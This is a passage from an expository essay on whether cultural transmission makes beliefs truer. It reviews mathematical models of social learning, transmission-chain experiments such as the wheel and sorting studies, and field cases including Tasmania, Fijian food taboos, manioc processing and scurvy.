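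In the example above, suppose that everyone is a critical learner and that checking is free and always accurate. Half of the disturbances leave the environment as it was, so its state changes in only one generation in twenty. In the other nineteen, everyone copies the right behaviour and no one needs to investigate. Average fitness is 1.975 instead of 1.5, and everyone ends up with a true belief. Enquist and colleagues find that no rival strategy can invade such a population unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes a great deal, or copying reduces fitness much more than investigating does.

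The gain in truth depends on how often learners notice wrong behaviour. If they notice it one time in five, about 86% of them will be right in the long run, and if they notice it one time in fifty, about 58% will be. But they check whether the behaviour is satisfactory, not whether the belief behind it is true. For example, a farmer might learn to bury fish with her seed corn to please the spirit of the field. She gets a good harvest, so she has no reason to investigate, and she teaches her children about the spirit as well as the fish. A snerdwump can't succeed with a false belief in this way, because its only belief is about which state the environment is in, and it behaves correctly only if that belief is true.

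### Many learners and a few lucky mistakes

People also choose whom to copy. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, cites field and laboratory evidence that people pay special attention to the skilled, the successful and the prestigious. In his model, all N learners try to copy the most skilled person they know of. Most of them fail. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and now and then someone surpasses the original by luck or experiment. If the copies follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, average skill changes in each generation by

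−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The first term is what people lose by copying badly. The rest is what they gain by copying the best person and not an average one, and it grows with N because the best of a thousand people is usually better than the best of ten. Average skill therefore rises only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times β, the critical number of learners is about 616. With 800 learners, skill rises by 0.26β in a generation, and with 400 it falls by 0.43β. A harder skill, for which α is eight times β, needs about 1,670 learners. So if a population shrinks from 2,000 learners to 800, it will keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one.

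Cultural learning works better when people make different mistakes. If everyone made the same mistakes, nobody would surpass the original and there would be nothing better to copy. Henrich thinks that people make the obvious improvements to a craft within a few generations, and that later progress comes mostly from lucky errors and occasional experiments that others copy.

A craft can therefore improve without anyone understanding why. Suppose the best arrow-maker's arrows fly straight because of how she dries the wood, but she credits the song she sings over them. Her apprentices will copy the drying and the song, and probably her belief about the song. This is progress in the model, where the only measure is how straight the arrows fly.

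Many people learn crafts from a parent, who may not be the best person to copy. Henrich finds that learning from parents slows the change in skill but leaves the critical number of learners the same. In his equation, however, people who copy their parents lose no skill on average, which is hard to accept when other learners lose so much.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why the Aboriginal people of Tasmania seem to have lost much of their technology. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. The people of southern Australia, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

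Loss seems to explain at least some of the difference. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear across Tasmania at around the same time, although early European visitors caught enormous numbers of fish there. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, which fits the prediction that people can improve at easy skills while losing hard ones.

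To estimate N, Henrich started from about 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact, halved this because men and women did different work, and left out children and older people. That gives about 800 learners, which is enough to maintain a skill only if α is less than about 7.3 times β. But nobody had measured α or β for any of the lost skills, though Henrich hoped experiments would. Without measurements, we can explain any outcome by supposing that α/β was above 7.3 for the skills that disappeared and below it for those that survived. The model therefore shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

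Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had good reasons to give up clothing and fishing. One suggested that grease and ochre on the skin kept out the weather better, and another that seals and birds were a better source of food. Henrich replies that the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place and had sewn clothing, fishing nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. This is good evidence against the claim that such things are useless on a cold coast, but weaker evidence for Henrich's own explanation, which depends on the number of learners, because the Tasmanians and the Fuegians may have differed in many other ways.

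Even the facts are disputed. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich notes, however, that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. In 2016, a group that included several archaeologists argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, in Tasmania or elsewhere. Defenders of the idea replied that these critics had ignored findings linking population size to rates of innovation. Even if everyone agreed about what happened in Tasmania, a single case would be weak evidence for a general law.

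If the Tasmanians did lose these skills, they lost knowledge, but their other beliefs may have been just as true as before. However, people who give up a practice may also lose the experiences that would correct their beliefs about it. European visitors recorded that the Tasmanians were disgusted at the thought of eating fish and refused it when offered. If they had come to believe that fish was bad to eat, nobody would have tried any and found out otherwise.

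### Copying more faithfully

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to compare the effects of losing and creating cultural traits. The simulated culture starts with two of ten possible basic traits. At each of 5,000 steps it either loses a trait or gains one by inventing it from scratch, modifying an existing trait or combining two. Complex culture built up only when losses made up no more than half of the steps, and it became much richer when that share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate by itself accounted for 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination accounted for 30%, and the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

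The threshold of one half comes mostly from how the model works. Every step adds or removes one trait, so a culture is bound to shrink if more than half of its steps are losses. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for how faithfully people copy, and they note that nobody has measured copying fidelity for different species or different kinds of social learning. We therefore can't compare their 50% with the limit of about 7% on copying loss in the earlier model.

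Forgetting very little also had a disadvantage in the simulation. Each trait had a usefulness score, and the culture tended to lose less useful traits first. But when modification was common and loss was rare, poor versions of a trait accumulated beside the good ones, and no single best version took over. Lewis and Laland connect this with the harmful traditions that many human societies keep. False beliefs could accumulate even more easily, because selecting for usefulness removes useless tools but not harmless false beliefs.

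### A chain of reasonable learners

The models so far assume that people copy what others do, but a learner often has to infer what someone believes from a few remarks, and the learner's own expectations influence the result. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens when each person in a long chain learns this way, and only from the person before. They were studying language, but their proof applies to hypotheses of any kind.

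Suppose there are two hypotheses about some red berries, that they are safe and that they are poisonous, and that they are in fact safe. Every learner starts with the same prior, 0.8 for "poisonous" and 0.2 for "safe". Each learner hears one remark from the previous learner, which matches what that person believes 90% of the time. A learner who hears that the berries are safe then uses Bayes's theorem:

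P(poisonous | hears "safe") = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.308.

For a learner who hears that they are poisonous, the probability is about 0.973. The learner now has to settle on one belief. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners *sample*, meaning they adopt each hypothesis with the probability they have just calculated for it. People in experiments often match their choices to probabilities in this way.

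If the previous learner believes that the berries are safe, the next one will believe that they are poisonous with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.374. The probability of switching from "poisonous" to "safe" is only about 0.094. In 1,000 separate chains that each begin with someone who correctly believes that the berries are safe, the second learner has the true belief in 626 on average, the third in 427 and the sixth in 234. The number settles at 200, because about 75 of the 200 chains with the true belief then switch to the false one at each step, and about 75 of the other 800 switch back.

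So the chains end up 80% "poisonous" and 20% "safe", which is the prior. They would end up there if every first learner had been wrong, too. The general proof is short. If the hypothesis h is already as common as its prior P(h), then the data d that learners hear occur with probability P(d), and the share of the next learners who adopt h is

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over everything a learner might hear. The first step is Bayes's theorem, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the things that a believer in h might say add up to one.

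This calculation does not depend on whether the berries are safe. If they had been poisonous, the same chains would have ended up 80% right. Every learner reasons correctly from the prior and the remark, but nobody checks the belief by trying a berry. If transmission is all there is, this weakens the reply from learning, because the founders' discoveries fade and people drift back to the expectations they started with. If evolution gave them inaccurate expectations, their beliefs will end up inaccurate too. Griffiths and Kalish stress, however, that a prior need not be innate. It can also reflect limits on memory or what people know about other subjects.

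Clearer speech slows the drift but doesn't change the true belief's final share. If remarks match the speaker's belief 99% of the time, the true belief falls into the minority after sixteen steps instead of two, but still ends at 20%. Perfectly clear remarks would stop the drift, but they would preserve a founder's belief whether it was true or false.

If learners always adopt the more probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the outcome changes, but the truth still has no influence on it. In the example, everyone then believes what they hear, and because one remark in ten is misleading, the chain switches between the two beliefs and spends half its time on each. If the prior for "poisonous" is above 0.9, every learner believes it whatever they hear. Griffiths and Kalish find that learners of this kind also generally favour hypotheses with a high prior, though the exact result depends on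 how noisy the remarks are and how much the hypotheses overlap.

### Adding evidence

The obvious remedy is to let learners observe the world for themselves. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) found that whether this helps in the long run depends on what people pass on. Suppose each learner also tries one berry, and that people feel well 70% of the time after eating a safe berry and 30% of the time after eating a poisonous one.

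Suppose first that each learner also gets one result that the previous learner made up to fit her own belief, and can't tell it from a real one. About 28% of the learners far down the chain will believe the truth, compared with 29% of learners who try one berry and never speak to anyone. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) gives the general result that learners at the end of such a chain do no better than someone who learns only from the world. The made-up results reflect the previous learners' prior as well as their evidence, but each learner treats them as new facts about berries.

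Now suppose that people pass on how probable they think each hypothesis is, and that the next learner starts from there. The odds begin at 4 to 1 against the berries being safe. Each good result multiplies the odds in favour of "safe" by 7/3, and each bad one divides them by the same amount. If seven of the first ten learners feel well and three feel ill, the odds become

(1/4) × (7/3)⁷ ÷ (7/3)³ ≈ 7.4 to 1 in favour,

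a probability of 88%. After twenty learners with results in the same proportion, it is 99.5%. The twentieth learner knows as much as one person who had tried all twenty berries. The prior that ruled the earlier chain now matters less and less, as long as it didn't give the truth a probability of zero.

This is probably the best result for the reply from learning, but it assumes that people know how strongly their evidence supports each hypothesis. Suppose safe berries ripen in a season of fevers, so that people feel ill after eating them six times in ten, but everyone still assumes the rate for safe berries is three in ten. The same careful procedure will then make people more and more certain that the berries are poisonous. And if two hypotheses predict the same results, as with the "tiger creatures" of Plantinga's tribe, no result changes the odds between them, so passing on exact probabilities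 doesn't help.

People don't usually tell one another exact probabilities. Whalen and colleagues modelled learners who have to sort eight objects into two categories. Each learner sees a few of the correct answers and passes on one complete sorting, without saying how sure they are of any part of it. In the model, errors fall over the first few generations and then level off, often before learners have found the right answer. When learners instead pass on everything they believe, with probabilities, they always find it eventually.

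Beppu and Griffiths conclude that observing other learners' behaviour is not enough for knowledge to accumulate. Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects that if this were true, we could not explain how people first became able to communicate their beliefs. The objection seems right if the conclusion is about culture in general, because critical learners accumulate knowledge by copying behaviour and testing it, and Henrich's learners accumulate skill by copying the best performer. But Beppu and Griffiths's learners each learn from only one person and can't distinguish that person's output from the facts.

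### Copying the most accurate scientist

Mesoudi and colleagues (2013) treat both technology and science as prime examples of cumulative cultural evolution. But it is easier to tell that an arrow has missed than that a theory is false. The philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt nevertheless applied a model of cumulative culture to science in 2012, and argued that scientists could collectively get closer to the truth even though each of them is biased. Krist Vaesen and Wybo Houkes replied in *Modelling the Truth of Scientific Beliefs with Cultural Evolutionary Theory* (2014) that, because of a simplifying assumption, this model largely failed to capture what it was meant to. They instead simulated individual scientists to study when science progresses and when it declines.

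Henrich's equation can be applied to the accuracy of scientists' beliefs instead of skill at a craft. Copying the most accurate scientist instead of an average one then gives an advantage of β ln N, but this assumes that everyone can tell whose beliefs are the most accurate. If scientists copy whoever seems most convincing and get only half that advantage, the critical number of scientists rises from 616 to 616², or about 380,000. If how convincing people seem is unrelated to whether they are right, accuracy will fall no matter how many scientists there are.

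## Laboratory experiments: what chains of learners preserve and lose

Psychologists can test some of these models on people with *transmission chains*, experiments in which each participant learns from what the previous one produced. Most of these experiments measure how well people do a task. A few also measure what people believe about the task, and performance and beliefs don't always improve together.

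### Faster wheels

Maxime Derex and three colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, and each spoke had a weight with 12 possible positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 settings. Each student had five tries and saw the wheel's speed after each one. The next student in the chain received the last two settings and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's were fast.

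The experiment had 14 chains of five students. Average speed on the last try rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154.

After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster. A wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it starts faster if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. Students in the first generation averaged 4.6 correct answers out of ten, and students in the fifth averaged 4.5. The later students had much faster wheels but apparently no better idea of why they were fast.

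In another 14 chains, students also passed on a short written theory. Speeds rose about as much as before. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both principles. Fifteen learned only that the weights should be close to the axle, 17 learned only about the centre of mass, and 18 got an irrelevant theory. Students who had learned to keep the weights close mostly built balanced wheels. They understood the effect of the weights' distance from the axle better than students without a theory, but the centre of mass worse. Theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect.

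These theories were true but incomplete, so a true belief can make it harder to discover another one, probably because it narrows what people try. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels also did worse on the centre of mass. But students who inherited a theory also inherited two wheels, which probably fitted the theory, so the wheels may have partly caused the narrowing.

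In Lyon, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment for *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* and found that understanding did improve along with speed. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of the team, they thought the original test was flawed because it included a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it a third of the time. The team wrote new tests of 24 questions without this option and added a control group who never used the wheel.

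The objection is fair, but it does not explain the flat scores well, because every generation in Lille took the same test. If students wasted a third of their answers, a real rise from 5 to 8 out of ten would have looked like a rise from 3.3 to 5.3, which would still be easy to see. But a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

A third version, with 90 people in Gothenburg, suggests the answer depends on how we measure understanding. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes how all participants passed on written theories, which were scored from 0 to 4 for correct information. Scores rose by about 0.4 points a generation over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels rose only slightly, and were unrelated to the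 speed of people's wheels or the quality of their theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test is flawed, because people practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

The written theories are probably the best evidence here on whether beliefs became truer, because theories, unlike wheels, can be true or false. But everyone after the first person in a chain had read the previous theory before writing their own, so a good theory may only show that its writer copied the previous one. It is hard to say how much people understood if they could write down the right principle but couldn't use it to pick the faster of two wheels.

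All three experiments found that chains produce faster wheels, and their results differ only on whether people learn why the wheels are faster. We should expect roughly this if every run down the track tests a belief about which settings are fast, while few runs test a belief about why they are fast. No student in the Lille experiment worked alone for 25 tries, so the experiment does not show that a chain of five does better than one persistent person.

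### Choosing whom to learn from

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, did make a comparison of this kind. Each of their 3,450 participants saw six pictures with a hidden order. They could compare two at a time, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Participants scored more for finding the order with fewer comparisons. A method of sorting yields a belief about the order, which is either right or wrong, so the experiment is about ways of forming beliefs as well as about skill.

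Participants discovered several methods that computer scientists already knew. The most common, selection sort, compares all 15 pairs in a fixed sequence and always finds the right order. Gnome sort compares neighbouring pictures, moves a misplaced one back until no more swaps are needed, then returns to where it left off. It sometimes needs only five comparisons, but it is harder to learn because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

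Ten groups of 15 people first worked on the problem individually, and each group then became the first generation of two separate populations. In one, the members of each later generation saw the scores of eight people from the previous generation and chose up to three to learn from. In the other, they learned from the previous generation without seeing any scores. Each population lasted 12 generations. People who worked alone scored 0.33 on average, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. In the last four generations, people who couldn't see scores averaged 0.43 and people who could averaged 0.51.

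Only 13% of the people who worked alone used gnome sort. It became the leading method in eight of the ten populations where learners could see scores, while selection sort led in nine of the ten where they couldn't.

Gnome sort spread even though people were bad at copying it. About 65% of those who learned from a high scorer did not become high scorers. In the earlier model of inheritance, copying loss above about 7% kept a population mostly wrong, but nobody in that model chose whom to learn from. Suppose one person in a group of 15 discovers a good method. Each of the 15 people in the next generation sees the scores of eight predecessors, so on average eight of them see the discoverer's score. If all eight choose to learn from the discoverer and 35% succeed, about three people will have the method. If everyone instead picks three people at random, an average of three will pick the discoverer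 and about one will succeed, so the method could easily die out.

In a follow-up, people worked alone for 52 tries, as many as four generations would have had. They did worse than people who could choose high scorers to learn from, but better than people who learned from others without seeing their scores.

Accurate scores, visible to everyone, made this choice much easier than it usually is. Selection sort and gnome sort both find the right order when people follow them correctly, so gnome sort spread because it was quicker, not because it was more reliable. The experiment shows that people can preserve a difficult method if they can see that it works. It does not show whether they would recognise the person with the truest beliefs about a subject where no such scores exist.

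### Drifting back to what people expect

According to the theorem about chains of Bayesian learners, beliefs that pass from person to person without new evidence drift towards the learners' prior. Kalish, Griffiths and a colleague tested this on 288 psychology students in Louisiana. Each student saw horizontal bars of different widths and tried to set a vertical bar to the matching height. During training, the computer showed the "correct" height after each attempt. The student's answers on a later test, given without corrections, became the "correct" heights for the next student in the chain.

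The experiment had 32 chains of nine students. In eight of them, the first student learned that wider bars went with taller ones. The other chains began with the reverse rule, a U-shaped relation or random pairs. Earlier research had suggested that people expect wider to go with taller, and 28 of the 32 chains ended with that rule, usually within a few generations. Only two of the eight chains that began with the reverse rule also ended with it.

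The eight chains that began with the expected rule kept it, but they would have ended up with it anyway. The computer corrected students after every attempt in training. After the first generation, however, the corrections came from the previous student's guesses, so even a careful student who learned from every correction would learn the mistakes in those guesses.

Real feedback weakens this drift but may not stop it. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) had 250 people in 25 chains copy a virtual arrowhead design from memory, to find out what shape people expected. Another 1,000 people, also in chains of ten, copied a design from memory, then had four practice hunts and saw how well their arrowhead had done after each one. The best design was different in each of four environments. People averaged 950 points where it was closest to the expected shape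 and 856 where it was furthest away.

The result follows from a simple balance. Let μ be the expected width of an arrowhead and θ the best width. In each generation, practice moves the current width x a fraction a of the way towards θ, and imperfect memory moves it a fraction λ of the way back towards μ. The width stops changing, apart from random variation, when a(θ − x) = λ(x − μ), which gives

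x = μ + [a / (a + λ)] × (θ − μ).

The chains settled about a third of the way from the expected design to the best one, so memory must have influenced the design about twice as strongly as practice did. For example, where people expected a base about 103 pixels wide and the best width was 75, the formula gives about 94. The designs stopped improving after roughly three generations, even though everyone still received accurate scores.

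This is a problem for the reply from learning, because it shows that people can get accurate feedback in every generation and still never reach the right answer. But four practice hunts is very few, and memory would have mattered less if people had received an exact drawing of the previous design. The students in Lille received exact settings for their wheels and came much closer to the best possible result.

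### Passing on a warning

People usually learn about risks from conversation, where information is neither copied exactly nor scored. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied what happens to information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, as people pass it on. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with different views of the chemical, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on, for up to ten people.

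In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and only three reached the last, all of them distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which survived. After the first two steps, each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each further step. At that rate, about 13% would survive nine steps.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker made about 11% as many reassuring statements as the first, and about 24% as many alarming ones. Speakers who thought triclosan was more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though this link was fairly weak. Listeners' own views moved towards the balance of reassuring and alarming statements they heard. People therefore passed on an attitude to triclosan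 better than the reasons for it.

Moussaïd and colleagues also built a simulation in which each speaker adjusts the message slightly to fit their own view. In a group that shares a bias, the message can strengthen that bias even if it first supported the opposite view. Other researchers who used similar chains found that letting people see the original information again did little to reduce the bias, though people who knew more about the subject were less affected.

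The people at the end of the chains may have been right to worry about triclosan, because the evidence about its risks was unclear. But they would probably have become just as worried if the chemical had been harmless, so their view was not reliable even if it was true. They also had little reason to be careful, since everyone received 15 euros whatever they said.

Retelling something accurately does not make it true. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* describes an experiment in which chains of people retold factual and fictional passages. A chain could repeat the fictional passage word for word without passing on any facts. An experiment on whether beliefs become truer therefore has to compare them with the world as well as with what the first person in the chain said.

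### Is copying necessary?

Researchers also disagree about how much human culture depends on copying. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that others have exaggerated its importance, especially that of copying one particular person. He emphasises individual learning and *niche construction*, in which people change the surroundings that others grow up and learn in. One of his examples is the stone handaxe. No two stones are alike, so a toolmaker can't succeed by repeating a fixed series of movements and has to respond to the stone at hand.

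Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, accept that individual learning and niche construction matter, but think Sterelny has shown only that copying is not enough for skill, not that it is unnecessary. Their best example is language. A child cannot work out from looking at a dog that it is called "dog", so the child has to reproduce the sound that other people make. If language requires copying, so does every skill that people learn through language. They also point out that someone can copy parts of a skill from several people, as fans do when they pick up a chant from a crowd.

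The argument from language is strong, but it doesn't show how toolmakers learned to shape stone. Sterelny could agree that a toolmaker learned to speak by copying and still say that she learned to shape stone mostly by working with it. Moore and Tennie themselves say the evidence suggests that copying did not play a major role in early handaxes. They think copying is more likely to have been involved in later ones, from around 800,000 years ago, but regard this as unsettled.

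The difference between learning to make stone tools and learning to use words matters more to the question of truth than who is right about handaxes. If a toolmaker is wrong about a stone, it breaks badly, so she can discover the mistake even if her teacher was wrong too. A word works as long as everyone uses it the same way. People who copy a belief because everyone around them has it, as they copy words, may never find out that it is false.

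The sorting experiment suggests that both copying and individual adaptation matter. People learned complex methods mainly from demonstrations, but they still had to adapt each step of gnome sort to a new set of pictures. The wheel experiments can't settle the dispute, because the researchers gave participants the exact settings of earlier wheels, so participants didn't have to be good at copying.

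### Short chains and visible scores

*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this kind of experiment, reports that chains and groups are more likely to improve if people can teach or talk, and if groups are large or only partly connected. It also concludes that people can improve a technique without understanding it, as long as they selectively copy successful solutions. In the wheel and sorting experiments, people could see from a score which solutions had succeeded. The Louisiana students also got feedback after every attempt, but only the first generation's feedback gave information about the original rule.

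Högberg and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from such experiments about how human technology evolved. A "generation" in Gothenburg took 20 to 35 minutes. Participants moved the weights by computer, and many did not notice at first that there was a real wheel in the room. By contrast, someone who learns to hunt with a bow handles the materials for years and may go hungry if the bow is bad. Nearly all the participants were university students and had learned some physics at school.

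Short chains make it hard to tell where a population's beliefs will end up. In the earlier model, after three generations, a population with perfect copying was only six percentage points ahead of one with 10% copying loss. An experiment with five generations and a few dozen people could easily miss a difference that small, even though the first population will end up mostly right and the second mostly wrong.

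Scoring also limits what the experiments can show. Researchers can score an answer only if they already know the right one, so they choose tasks with known answers and quickly tell participants how they did. They can withhold the scores, but participants then cannot look for evidence beyond what the researchers provide, whereas people outside the laboratory sometimes can. A student in Lille who wondered why a wheel was fast could only move four weights and watch, while an engineer with the same question could film the wheel, change the slope or build a different wheel.

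## Field and historical records: traditions that work and traditions that are true

People who inherit a tradition usually have no measure of how well it works, and the harm from a mistake may take years to appear. Manioc, also called cassava, is a starchy root that can release cyanide. The Tukanoans of South America scrape, grate and wash it to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid before drinking it, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Levy and Alfano point out in *Knowledge From Vice* that someone who skipped these steps would have trouble discovering the mistake, because only some people fall ill, and only after relying on manioc for a long time. Manioc became a staple in West Africa in the seventeenth century, but the method of making it safe did not arrive with it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some areas.

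Much the same happened with maize. Indigenous peoples of the Americas cook it with wood ash, lime or ground seashells. These alkalis release niacin, a vitamin that ordinary cooking leaves bound in the grain. Europeans adopted maize without this treatment, and many who lived mostly on it developed pellagra, a disease that can lead to dementia and death. Doctors noticed the link with maize but suspected an infection from spoiled grain. The American physician Joseph Goldberger disproved this in 1914, yet pellagra remained a serious problem in the United States into the 1940s.

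The people who already had the remedy could not have explained it either. Levy (2022) reports in *Culturing Belief* that when ethnographers asked them why they added ash, they often said only that it was their custom. They may not even have known that it prevented a disease, since nobody got pellagra where everyone cooked with ash.

### Poisonous fish in Fiji

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) gives much more detailed evidence about a tradition on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Reef fish there can cause ciguatera poisoning. Microscopic algae produce the toxin, which builds up along the food chain and reaches dangerous levels mostly in large predatory fish. The toxin can harm a foetus and can pass to a baby in breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% said fish had poisoned them at least once.

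Women on Yasawa avoid certain foods while pregnant or breastfeeding. Of 70 mothers, at least 87% said moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle were taboo in pregnancy. All five can be toxic, though most individual animals are safe, and villagers eat them regularly at other times. Fewer than 5% avoided yams, fruit or vegetables.

To find out whether the taboos work, Henrich and Henrich asked 75 women when they had suffered fish poisoning. In a year when a woman was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, her chance of it was 7.0%. It was 4.8% a year during the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding, which is about 30% and 60% lower. (Early pregnancy is a poor test, because many women then find the smell of fish disgusting and avoid it anyway.)

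Henrich and Henrich accept that the taboos may not explain the whole difference in rates. Nearly all the women kept them, so there were too few rule-breakers to form a comparison group, and the figures depend on women's memories of events many years earlier. But women crave fish while breastfeeding, so it is unlikely that they were simply eating less.

Even if the taboos explain all of it, the benefit is too small for any woman to notice in her own life. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. At these rates, the taboos would prevent about 2.7 × 0.027 + 4.7 × 0.043 ≈ 0.27 poisonings per woman, or roughly one for every four women over their lives.

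Unsurprisingly, then, hardly any of them had worked the taboos out for themselves. Henrich and Henrich, in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the evolution of Cultural adaptations*, report that 77% of the women said they had learned the taboos from their mothers and 61% from their grandmothers. Only 4% mentioned their own experience. About two thirds of mothers could name a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but many told the same story with different details. Someone who knew only these stories would have had no reason to avoid rock cod, shark or red snapper, another toxic fish.

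The women agreed that eating these animals could harm a baby, but disagreed about how. Levy mentions a belief that a child can take on features of whatever its mother ate, such as rough skin from shark. A woman might believe that she shouldn't eat shark, that shark could harm her baby, and that the harm would be rough skin. Only the last of these seems to be wrong, and she would be just as safe without believing it.

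During pregnancy, some women also avoided safe foods, 37% avoiding octopus and 19% freshwater eel. Villagers see freshwater eels as very similar to moray eels, so Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had heard little about freshwater eels extended the taboo to them. In support of this, the women who avoided freshwater eel agreed with the majority about the other foods less often (87% compared with 93%).

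A useful taboo can also weaken while the danger remains. In pregnancy, 90% of women avoided turtle and 87% avoided shark, but only 30% and 52% did so while breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich suggest that breastfeeding women need more food and that turtle and shark are the least toxic of the five, though they admit they thought of this explanation after seeing the figures. If they are right, people who copy successful mothers will learn whether a food is worth avoiding, but not necessarily whether it is dangerous.

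### Arctic skills

The Inuit made their winter clothing from caribou skins, which they had to take at the right time of year and repeatedly stretch, scrape and moisten. They cut the clothes to hold in heat but let moisture out, and added a ruff of wolverine fur. They also wore three layers of stockings and two kinds of boots. Many of these items are little use without the rest, and people also needed to know how to build snow houses, hunt with special tools and make fires without wood. Levy and Alfano conclude that the Inuit almost certainly built up this knowledge over many generations, with many people each adding a little.

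They support this with the fate of Sir John Franklin, whose ships got stuck in the ice near King William Island in the 1840s. Everyone aboard died, although the local Netsilik considered the island rich in resources. But Franklin's case is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had more than a hundred men, who would have been hard to feed even with Netsilik skills. Roald Amundsen later survived two winters in the region with Netsilik help, but he had only six men.

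The history of the Polar Inuit is better evidence. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many of their older members, and the group lost the knowledge of how to build kayaks and snow houses. The survivors had related skills and strong reasons to reinvent the lost ones, but they failed to do so for decades, and their numbers fell until migrants retaught them the skills in about 1862. A few deaths or a long isolation can remove a true belief from a whole population, as may have happened in Tasmania, even if the remaining people reason as well as before.

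Levy argues that individuals learn well from quick feedback but badly from effects that are slow and uncertain. A hunter finds out within hours that his boots leak, so Inuit beliefs about what keeps people warm were probably mostly true, whatever they thought the reasons were. Even so, some improvements came by accident. Levy and Alfano describe a respected Inuit hunter who tried to steady his kayak with a rudder. His rudder did not work, but other hunters made their own. Theirs were so crude that they hid them under the water out of embarrassment, and there the rudders did steady the kayaks.

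### Scurvy

People who know only which steps to follow are in trouble when they have to change one. The history of scurvy, a disease caused by lack of vitamin C, shows how a wrong explanation can then lead them to ruin a working remedy. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to its ships generally in the 1790s, and scurvy became rare in the fleet.

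Nobody yet knew about vitamin C, however, and many people thought the acid in the juice was the cure. Limes are just as sour, so the navy's switch to West Indian limes in the 1860s seemed harmless. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and processing destroyed much of that. Steamships had made voyages shorter, so few sailors were at sea long enough to fall ill. When scurvy returned on polar expeditions, many doctors decided that citrus juice had never been a reliable cure and blamed tainted meat instead.

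The false belief about acid did no harm while the navy used lemons, but it became harmful when people relied on it to choose a substitute. When lime juice failed, they could have concluded that the acid theory was wrong, but many instead gave up the true belief that fresh citrus prevents scurvy. In terms of the earlier model of learning, a true belief failed a test and a false one replaced it.

### Divination and rainmaking

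Lemon juice worked, but *divination* seems to give no information. It is the use of supernatural or magical means to discover hidden facts or future events, and people in very many societies have relied on it. Anthropologists often explain it as a way to calm fears, settle disputes or justify power. Hong and Henrich (2021) argue in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* that most people who use it simply want accurate answers.

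Their evidence includes interviews with 76 villagers from two ethnic groups in southwestern China, the Yi and the Wa. Nearly all (96%) thought some diviners were better than others, and people compared asking several diviners to getting a second medical opinion. When someone is ill, a Yi diviner may drop an egg yolk into water and read the bubbles to learn which animal to sacrifice to the spirit responsible. A doubtful client can ask another diviner to check the answer by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client starts again and continues until they are favourable. Because clients repeat the check until they get a favourable result, it can never count against the method, though it looks careful.

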